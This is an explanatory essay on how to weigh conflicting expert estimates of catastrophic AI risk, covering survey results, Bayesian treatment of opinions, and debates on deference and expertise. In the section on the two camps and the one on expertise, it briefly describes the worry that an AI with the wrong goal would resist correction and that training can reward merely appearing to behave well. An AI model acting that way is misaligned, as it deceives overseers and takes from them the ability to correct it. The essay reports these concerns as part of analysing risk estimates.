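# How to weigh expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk when the experts have not engaged each other's arguments

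## Who disagrees about catastrophic AI risk, and by how much

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause mass death or permanently end human control over the future. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have been estimating its probability for about ten years, and they disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both listed at 10% or more.

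Forecasters would normally rely on expert consensus, but, as the writer Richard Hanania complains, there is none on catastrophic AI risk. Many of the experts who give estimates also have not looked hard at the other side's reasons, or at the subject at all. In the largest of the surveys below, only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, according to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), the lead researcher's account of the survey's methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of the 671 respondents asked about other people's worries attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much weight to give the mere fact that a respected person says 20%, or 0.1%, when that person may never have encountered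 the best objection.

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Odds express the same judgement as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Odds are useful here because percentages obscure large differences near 0% and 100%. Credences of 0.01% and 1% look almost identical on a chart that runs to 100%, but their odds differ by a factor of about 100, and anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should treat them very differently. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's odds differ by a factor of at least ten million.

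### The two camps

People in the concerned camp give AI catastrophe a substantial probability. They expect companies to build systems more capable than people at almost everything, and they doubt that training can determine what such a system will pursue. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, because correction would keep it from achieving that goal, and a sufficiently capable system might resist successfully.

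Sceptics give catastrophe a very small probability. They see AI as a tool that people build, buy and switch off, and they expect its effects to spread slowly enough for institutions to notice and repair faults. They also argue that the case for concern requires many steps to all be right, and that long chains of argument about the future have usually had a faulty step.

Plenty of people belong to neither camp, and some refuse to give a probability at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter either from the record of similar events or from a trusted theory. They argue that extinction by AI has neither, so estimates of it are guesswork. Hinton partly agrees. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI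 killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In public argument, a refusal to give a number is easily mistaken for a low estimate.

### What each group answers

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed about 20,000 authors from six leading AI publication venues, and 2,778 replied. For the survey's most quoted question, it asked a random part of the sample for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential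 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0 to 70%. The median alone is therefore a poor summary of the researchers' views, since about one in twenty said 70% or more and at least as many said zero.

The other respondents got one of two variants of the question. One added a limit of 100 years, and the median stayed at 5%. The other narrowed the cause to human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. That is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could bring about the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. Perhaps naming a mechanism made it easier to picture. Respondents were assigned to variants at random, so medians can evidently differ by a factor of two without any real difference of opinion.

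The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In the May and June 2026 wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists forecast a far more specific outcome, that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. They also answered under two assumptions about progress to 2030: slow, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' unconditional medians below come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the superforecasters'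 come from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters are less worried than the experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity, but if anything more worried about serious accidents. Their scepticism therefore seems to be mainly about how far the harm would go.

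*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher short-term figures. They come from a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the kinds they knew about. "Catastrophic", the top severity level, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts thought that if governments and companies carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030. The highest mean estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

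In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of control over the future, by 2050. This outcome is close to the AI Impacts one, apart from the 2050 deadline. Three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

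The best-known estimates come from individuals. Besides the two extremes, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at above 95%, Bengio at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that it is unclear why this post drew such a strong reaction, since people inside the industry had voiced the same worry before.

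### How much of the gap comes from the question

Harford contrasts such figures with the practice of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered experiments on forecasting and requires every forecast to have a measurable outcome and a deadline. Many of the numbers that circulate as "p(doom)", the probability of doom, lack one or both, and they change as people repeat them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's description of the outcome as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He later told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction when introducing its own more careful forecasts. The Irish Times'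 *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives Hubinger's "next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the time allowed by more than half. Hinton's estimate is 10–20% on one list and 50% on another, in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

The severity of the event being forecast makes the largest difference to the estimates. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 and the LEAP experts gave 0.3% by the same year, but the first figure covers a loss of $100 billion and the second requires some 800 million deaths. The LEAP experts also forecast a smaller disaster, which allows a rough check. They gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and appear to have put a one-in-four chance on its coming by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies about 15% by 2031. (If the one-in-four was unconditional, the figure is 25%.) Either figure is close to the Delphi experts' 21.5%, now that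 the events are of roughly similar size. The match is partly luck, because the LEAP event needs only 50 deaths, while the Delphi figure is a mean for one risk out of 24 and also counts intangible harm. Still, one person could hold both the 21.5% and the 0.3% estimates without contradiction. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that the forecasting tournaments that produced 0.01–0.35% by 2030 counted only catastrophes hundreds of times larger.

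Estimates also depend on the deadline. The LEAP experts' median is 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, so two people who give those figures may hold the same view and have different deadlines in mind. The most-quoted AI Impacts question has no deadline.

Forecasts also depend on conditions that forecasters often leave unstated, such as how fast AI progresses. Suppose two people both accept the experts' medians for 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and treat these as the only two possibilities. If the first gives rapid progress a one-in-eight chance, their overall figure is 3%; if the second gives it seven in eight, theirs is 9%. Their figures differ only because they disagree about how fast the technology will progress over the next few years, since they agree on how dangerous each pace would be. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is also conditional. His published claim is that everyone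 dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and someone who thought that nobody would build it could accept the claim and still rate the overall danger low.

Forecasts also depend on what people are expected to do about the risk. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some low forecasts must already allow for governments banning or curbing the technology, so those forecasts are no argument against curbs. The LEAP results lend this some support. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a huge one could happen. In the Delphi study, the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures.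 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger difference. The audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, with an added qualification containing the word "unimpeded", and its median was around 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. Little of that gap can safely be attributed to the added wording, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and answered more than two years later.

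### What remains

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, compares two forecasts of AI catastrophe. In 2023, nine forecasters estimated a 30.5% chance of one killing most of humanity by 2200. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, the estimate was 2.1% for one killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. She concludes in The Irish Times that such predictions are all over the place because the people making them are clueless. The later deadline would explain little of the gap if the yearly risk stayed constant, since 2.1% by 2100 would grow only to about 5% by 2200. The difference in severity widens the gap, because the higher estimate is for the more extreme outcome. The two forecasts are compatible only if most of the risk falls after 2100.

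When everyone answers the same question, people within a group differ far more than the groups do. The LEAP experts and superforecasters were asked about the same outcome and dates, and their medians differ by only a factor of two or three, hardly more than the difference the AI Impacts team got by rewording a question. But the researchers whose answers ranged from 0 to 70% had all read the same sentence, as had the Chalmers mathematicians and the colleagues who called the evidence very weak.

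The cleanest measurement comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project whose 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. All of them forecast the same outcome, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all of them domain experts (people with professional knowledge of the subject), gave 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In odds, these are 0.25 and 0.0012, which differ by a factor of about 200.

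## When another person's opinion is evidence

Getting from the sceptical group's 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% takes evidence that is about 200 times as probable if an AI catastrophe is coming as it is if none is coming. That factor is a likelihood ratio: the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, is simplest in the odds form given in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*:

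odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone.

A person's opinion is evidence only to the extent that they would have said something else had the facts been different. A smoke alarm that sounds constantly is no evidence of fire, even when there is one. Researchers can't observe a catastrophe in 2060, so their opinions can depend on whether one will happen only through present facts, such as how training shapes a system's goals or how companies treat warnings. Those opinions can't be better evidence about the outcome than the facts are, which is a reason to expect fairly modest likelihood ratios.

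### A forecaster who starts at 5%

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 5% in AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19, and hears someone call the risk high. The speaker belongs to a worried group, in which 80% of members would say "high risk" if the catastrophe were coming and 60% would say it if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, so the odds become 1.33 to 19 and the credence rises to 6.6%.

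Now suppose the speaker comes from a mostly sceptical group, in which 30% would say "high risk" if the catastrophe is coming and 10% would say it if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so the credence rises to 13.6%. Members of this group are less likely to say "high risk" in either case, but when one of them does, it is stronger evidence because false alarms are much rarer.

A person can also be more likely to say "high risk" when that claim is false than when it is true, for example 60% of the time against 50%. The ratio is then 0.83, and the forecaster's estimate should fall to 4.2%. The table also shows what the estimate should be if each speaker says "low risk" instead.

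| Speaker | Says "high risk" if catastrophe is coming | Says it if not | Credence after "high risk" | Credence after "low risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a worried group | 80% | 60% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Member of a sceptical group | 30% | 10% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Someone who tends to get it backwards | 50% | 60% | 4.2% | 6.2% |

For both of the ordinary groups, the group's less usual answer moves the forecaster further. This holds only if the forecaster came across the speaker by chance. If a journalist searches through 50 sceptics for one who is worried, and the sceptics form their views independently, the search will succeed 99.5% of the time even if no catastrophe is coming. "A sceptic is worried" then has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

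A forecaster has to guess these percentages because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare opinions with. The guess is worth making because it requires estimating both how likely a sensible person would be to express the opinion if it were true and how likely the same person would be to express it if it were false. People tend to consider only the first.

### Three ways to move away from an opinion

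People who distrust an expert often say they are "updating away" from the expert's view. They may mean that they are undoing an update they already made, giving the opinion no weight, or treating it as evidence for the opposite view. These lead to very different credences.

The forecaster again starts at 5%. A respected researcher calls the risk high, and the forecaster assumes that this researcher would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and the forecaster moves to 17.4%. Later the forecaster learns that the researcher has a strong motive to sound worried, and half the time would call the risk high whatever the evidence. In the other half the researcher judges as before. The chance of hearing "high risk" is then 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false, so the ratio is 1.5 and the right credence is 7.3%. The opinion still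 counts in favour of the claim, because 7.3% is above the original 5%, even though dropping ten points from 17.4% feels like moving away from the researcher's view.

If the researcher would have called the risk high no matter what, both probabilities are 100% and the ratio is 1. The opinion then has no weight, and the forecaster returns to 5%. Going below 5% would make sense only if the researcher's worry were evidence of safety.

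Bias of this kind can't make it so. Let b be the share of occasions on which bias settles the answer, and let p and q be the chances that the person would otherwise say "high risk" if it is true and if it is false. The likelihood ratio is

(b + (1 − b)p) / (b + (1 − b)q)

As long as p is larger than q, the ratio is above 1 for every b below 1. More bias moves the ratio closer to 1 but never below it. Money, ideology and temperament all have this effect if they push a person toward the same answer whether or not it is true. A forecaster who never gave the researcher's opinion any weight therefore has no earlier update to undo on learning of the motive, and would be wrong to drop from 5% to 3%.

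Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, draw the same distinction for people who discover that their own faculties are defective. An unreliable faculty tracks the truth poorly, whereas an anti-reliable one tends to be wrong, and they say the two discoveries call for "extremely different responses". A compass needle that swings at random is useless, but someone who knows that a needle is painted on the wrong end can use it as well as a working compass.

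Treating an opinion as evidence for the opposite therefore requires a reason to think the person is more likely to express it when it is false than when it is true. A company that knows its product is dangerous may need to advertise safety more than a company whose product is harmless, and in that case loud reassurance would be evidence of danger. A contrarian who always opposes a group of good judges would also be wrong more often than right, though someone who already knows what the judges think learns nothing from the contrarian. A long record of doing worse than chance would be the best evidence, but nobody can have one on AI catastrophe itself, and such records are rare on other subjects because being wrong that consistently requires some sensitivity to the truth.

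An outlandish opinion is harder to weigh. In *Preemptive Authority*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann considers an expert who forecasts that it will rain millstones tomorrow. Most people feel that the forecast discredits the expert, and Bayes' rule supports them, since an expert losing their mind is much more probable than a rain of millstones. The forecast then carries no weight, but it doesn't make millstones less likely than before. Dismissing experts this way is risky in the AI dispute, where each camp finds the other's numbers outlandish. Someone who dismisses Yampolskiy for saying 99.9%, or LeCun for saying 0.01%, purely because of the number is using their own estimate to reject evidence against that estimate.

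A worried opinion can also legitimately lower a credence. Suppose the forecaster at 5% expects a prominent member of the concerned camp to say 50% after studying the question for a year, but that person says 10%. This is good news even though it is twice the forecaster's own figure, because the person would probably have given a higher number if they had found worse evidence.

### When a weak argument counts against a view

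Arguments can disappoint in the same way. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the example of James, who applies to study mathematics at university. His maths teacher writes a reference that says he is punctual and polite. Neither quality counts against him, but the letter still hurts his application, because the teacher's silence about his mathematics is evidence as well as the praise. A teacher who knew James was good at maths, wanted him to get the place and didn't tell lies would almost certainly have mentioned it. The silence is therefore more probable if James is bad at maths. A tutor who hardly knows him would be silent either way, so the tutor's silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

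Harris and colleagues tested this on 95 Cardiff undergraduates, who rated from 0 to 100 whether a fictional student named James should get his place. A statement from his maths teacher that he was punctual and tried to look smart lowered the ratings. The same statement from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect. It raised the ratings when it followed the teacher's strong praise of his mathematical ability.

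The effect also depends on what the listener expects of the speaker. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) used a game with five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant who could see all five wanted to convince a judge that they averaged more than five inches (or, for other participants, less), and could show only one. Taken alone, a six-inch stick mildly supports the claim that the average is above five, but if it is the longest of the five, the average is probably nearer four. Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick they thought a contestant would show. After seeing a weak stick, the 485 who expected the strongest evidence leaned against the contestant's claim, with an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 averaged 50.1. The researchers didn't assign these expectations,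 so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were thinking.

For AI risk, a weak argument counts against a view when the person making it knows the subject, wants to persuade this particular audience, has room to make the case, and would pick the argument the audience would find strongest. Suppose the forecaster at 5% reads the most careful long statement of the case for concern and finds it weak. If the best case had a 40% chance of being that weak with a catastrophe coming, and an 80% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is one half and the forecaster's credence should fall to 2.6%. The first figure is as high as 40% because claims about the future can be true before anyone has a strong argument for them. A weak argument in a television interview should move the forecaster less, because the guest has ninety seconds and chooses something that viewers can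 follow. The chances there might be 70% and 75%, which would lower the credence only to 4.7%.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics. If the most thorough sceptics had only weak replies to the main arguments for concern, that would be some evidence that the arguments are right. But many sceptics have never looked for the best reply. When one of them dismisses the whole subject in a sentence, the forecaster learns very little about AI, but does learn that the sceptic put little thought into their low estimate, and should stop giving that estimate any weight.

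Some speakers also deliberately hold back their strongest argument. Barnett and colleagues point out that they may do this to seem neutral to an audience that is looking for an agenda. Scientists plausibly do this quite often when talking to journalists about human extinction.

### Whether an opinion still counts once its reasons are known

So far the forecaster has known people's opinions but little or nothing about their reasons. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that someone who fully knows the reasons for an opinion learns almost nothing more from the opinion itself. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they offer only their word, a listener should believe the geologist far more readily. If both present full technical cases of equal quality, with references that check out, the geologist's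 advantage mostly disappears.

His reasoning starts from a causal chain. When a claim is true, evidence and arguments for it tend to exist. Experts encounter these arguments and believe the claim because of them, and the truth has no other way of influencing what experts believe. A listener who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments probably exist, and so that the claim is probably true. A listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the inference. In the language of probability, the argument screens off the belief:

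P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

Once someone knows an expert's argument, the expert's belief in its conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, when it is on, makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

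The conclusion depends on two more premises, which Yudkowsky states. The listener must have heard everything that persuaded the expert, and must be able to judge it.

Listeners seldom hear all the reasons behind an expert's opinion. One commenter on the essay objected that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them, and Yudkowsky agreed. He also accepts that a better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and that some judgements rest on thirty years of experience that an expert can't pass on to a listener. He thinks global warming involves so many relevant observations that a layperson does better to choose which authority to trust.

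Sometimes the missing counterarguments don't exist yet. Garfinkel (2022) writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that the case made in the 2000s for a fast take-off, a rapid jump from modest AI to vastly superhuman AI, had significant gaps because its supporters hadn't dealt with many possible arguments for a slower course. Some of those arguments appeared in print later, and a number of people became much more sympathetic to a slow take-off. A reader in 2005 could have studied every published argument and still missed an important part of the subject.

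The premise that the listener can judge the argument is even weaker. Suppose half of all arguments of a certain kind contain a fatal flaw, and a listener never rejects a sound argument but notices only 40% of the flaws. When this listener finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound is 62.5%. Suppose also that specialists reject 90% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent of the listener's. If a specialist who knows the same argument rejects it, the chance that it is sound falls to about 16%. The specialist's opinion is enough to reverse the listener's conclusion, even though the listener has heard the whole argument. A listener who notices 99% of flaws would be 99% confident before hearing from the specialist and about 92% confident afterwards. How much an authority's opinion should still count once the listener has heard the argument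 therefore depends on how good the listener is at finding flaws, which most people have never tested.

Yudkowsky argues that people generally give authority too much credence when they could partly evaluate the argument themselves. A reader who replied 17 years later thinks much of the public now gives it too little. This reader says cranks win debates because listeners wrongly believe they can follow technical arguments, and because one hidden flaw can ruin an argument that otherwise looks fine. Neither offers measurements. It does follow that when a forecaster reads up on the subject, an opinion based on published reasoning the forecaster can follow loses most of its weight as separate evidence, while one based on twenty years of building AI systems keeps more.

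### Trusting one's own assessment

The remaining case is a forecaster who has read the arguments, reached a view, and found that respected people disagree. In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz separates two claims that people defend as modesty. He accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, but disputes that people must be able to point to specific information others lack before they may weigh their own view above others' or depart far from expert consensus.

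Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends something close to the disputed claim. Lewis thinks that on nearly every question a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among people at least as well placed to judge, with the person's own conviction counting as just one voice among them. He imagines two equally good judges who have discussed a tree at length, after which one still gives an 80% chance that it is an oak and the other gives 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would do best to say 60%, and over ten thousand such trees would make smaller errors this way than by favouring either judge. The judges have no better grounds than the outsider to favour either estimate, so they should say 60% too.

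Lewis argues that it isn't wasteful for the judges to set aside what they know about leaves, because each judge's number already reflects that judge's reasons, and adding them again would count them twice. Averaging also reduces error. If ten people's mistakes are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by about a third as much as a single estimate.

Lewis is most persuasive when he answers the excuses people give for trusting their own judgment over the experts'. A student who has just taken introductory economics may have an argument against the minimum wage that seems to settle the matter, but economists know that argument and remain divided, so they presumably know something else as well. Lewis asks people who explain away the experts' views as biased, "How are you better?" Ideology may distort professional economics, but it distorts amateur economics too, and the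 professionals still know more. Someone who believes they have a new insight can publish it and see whether the experts change their minds.

Yudkowsky's short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is largely an attack on this sort of modesty. Its main example is the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky believed was creating far too little money. He took this view from economists who criticised the bank, because he had seen them make correct predictions and thought their reasoning held up. When a friend asked how he could claim to know this, the modest reply would have been that the bank's governors were experienced specialists and he was not.

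His defence rests on incentives. Anyone who spots an error in the short-term price of a large company's shares can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading removes the error, so an amateur who disagrees with the market should assume the market is right. Nobody gets rich by correcting a central bank, and the Bank of Japan's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. A central bank's mistake can therefore last for years, and ordinary evidence is enough to conclude that it is making one. He also did not need to be a better economist than the governors. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he compares judging between experts to picking the likely winner among four runners, which is much easier than winning the race. He expects to take sides in existing expert disputes often, but to improve substantially on his civilisation's knowledge perhaps twice in a lifetime,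 if at all. He also recommends betting, and reports losing $25 by betting against the discovery of the Higgs boson.

Yudkowsky also has a more theoretical objection to modesty, which he takes to mean that people should judge their own reliability by the broadest class they belong to, such as everyone who thinks their reasoning is good, and ignore whatever sets them apart from the rest. By the same rule, a person who is wide awake should allow a one-in-three chance of being asleep, because dreamers mostly believe they are awake.

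The Japanese example is weaker than it looks. The bank changed course soon afterwards and real growth of 2.3% followed, but a commenter on the book pointed out that output per working-age adult had already grown by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States. Another commenter noticed that modesty would have led to Yudkowsky's answer too. He had sided with economists who had a good record against an institution he had reason to distrust, and someone who didn't understand the economics could have done the same.

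Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less than their slogans suggest. Lewis admits that nobody can defer without first deciding whom to defer to. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, well below what a poll of humanity would suggest, because he gives more weight to better-informed people. Yudkowsky defers completely to the stock market. They disagree mainly about how well an outsider can tell when experts are failing. Lewis says that the best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not.

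The argument from incentives partly supports Yudkowsky on AI catastrophe. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and a researcher whose estimate is badly wrong may never find out, so there is little reason to expect expert opinion to be as accurate as a share price. But nothing corrects the forecaster's own opinion either, and Lewis's question is hard to answer. Yudkowsky picked his economists partly because their predictions had come true, whereas with AI catastrophe a forecaster can check only predictions about nearer and smaller things. Lewis's advice to have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree is also little help to a forecaster who has to name a figure between 0.12% and 20%.

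Both methods need people's own judgements as inputs, and deference can distort these. A commenter on Lewis's essay describes simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own impression with the average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. Lewis also saw the problem. If three people's own judgements are 80%, 40% and 40%, the average is 53%. If one of the 40s has already moved to 60% in deference to the 80, the average is 60%, and the first person's opinion has counted one and a half times. His remedy is for each person to keep two credences. They should report the one "by my lights" to others and act on the one that takes everybody's views into account. People who publish estimates of AI risk seldom specify which of the two they are giving.

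## Which kinds of expertise bear on the question

An expert on one part of the AI dispute may know no more than anyone else about the rest. A forecast of AI catastrophe combines at least four judgements: how capable AI will become and when, whether its makers can give it safe goals, how people and governments will respond, and whether an AI that turned against people could cause mass death.

If a forecaster estimates each of the four probabilities assuming the earlier events have happened, the overall forecast is their product, so halving any one of them halves the forecast. For example, estimates of 80% for highly capable AI, 30% for unsafe goals, 40% for a failed response and 20% for mass death give 1.9%.

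### What each group knows

Machine-learning researchers know most about AI capabilities, at least in the short run. They know which methods have stopped improving and which impressive results depend on a trick, and those at the leading companies see new models before the public does. This knowledge helps much more with forecasts for next year than for 2060. For longer forecasts, it helps that superforecasters routinely ask how often similar predictions came true and that economists know how slowly past technologies spread.

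Safety researchers know the most about AI systems' goals. They study how training can reward a system for merely appearing to behave well, and why proposed remedies fail. Someone who has trained models for twenty years may never have studied these problems. But safety researchers haven't seen a system far more capable than people either, so they have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

How people and governments respond is a question for political scientists, historians and economists, who know how regulators behaved after past accidents and how competing firms treat the cost of safety. Superforecasters have practised on similar questions, such as whether a parliament will pass a law by a certain date. Computer scientists in both camps make confident claims on this subject without special knowledge of it. For example, the sceptics trust institutions to repair faults in time, while the concerned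 camp expects competition to prevent this.

Whether an AI could cause mass death depends on facts about pathogens, weapons and infrastructure that biologists and security specialists know best. Safety researchers have thought more about what an adversary smarter than people might try, and there is no record of past disasters involving such an adversary.

The two groups that gave 20% and 0.12% chances of catastrophe hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI will be built. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the Forecasting Research Institute's research director about these groups in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such a system, these figures imply that the concerned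 group saw about a 23% chance of catastrophe once it exists, and the sceptics about 0.13%. The groups may still expect powerful AI at different dates within the century, and Karger suspects that they pictured different things when they read the definition. Even so, expertise in building AI seems to bear most on whether such systems will be built, which is where these groups disagree least.

### Experts outside their own field

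Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The risk of AI catastrophe is also a hybridized question, so almost anyone who gives a confident overall probability is trespassing in at least one field.

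He thinks that people who notice they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence. The defence could be that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He argues that these defences seldom succeed.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes a similar charge against sceptics who are established AI researchers, under the heading "Wrong Experts". He points out that most AI experts don't do research on AI safety. He argues that someone who knows how to build AI doesn't necessarily know how to make it safe, just as someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go. He has a good case on the question of goals. A sceptical researcher might answer that the safety literature contains nothing worth knowing, but a researcher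 who hasn't read it can't use that defence. Ballantyne accepts the defence from people who dismiss astrology, but he warns that scholars dismiss other fields too readily and that recognising an empty field usually takes considerable effort.

The cement analogy has a weakness, though. A cement expert may not know where the exits should go, but does know how long the walls will stand in a fire. Similarly, arguments about unsafe goals rest partly on claims about what training produces, and machine-learning researchers have relevant evidence about those claims. Their objections deserve weight when they concern such a claim, and much less when they concern the whole subject.

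People also make the reverse charge, that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the risk. Yampolskiy replies that nobody needs to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. This is a good argument that outsiders can recognize a danger, but a poor defense of a probability estimate like his own 99.9% for AI catastrophe, because how probable a pandemic is depends on details that laboratory scientists know.

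A mistake by Yudkowsky shows how much the engineering can matter. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and write a program that could rapidly improve itself. As Garfinkel points out in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had stressed more. This criticism is less fair to safety researchers today, many of whom train and test models at the leading companies.

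Superforecasters' defence is that their skills carry over to AI, but the experiments that Ballantyne reviews suggest that skills carry over mainly between similar tasks. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. When professional historians explained the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents, those who specialised in other countries did worse than specialists in American history, but historians as a group did better than school pupils. Superforecasters may be in a similar position on AI. Their general skill probably helps, especially in predicting how governments will react in the next few years, but it is less useful for predicting what systems that nobody has yet seen will do.

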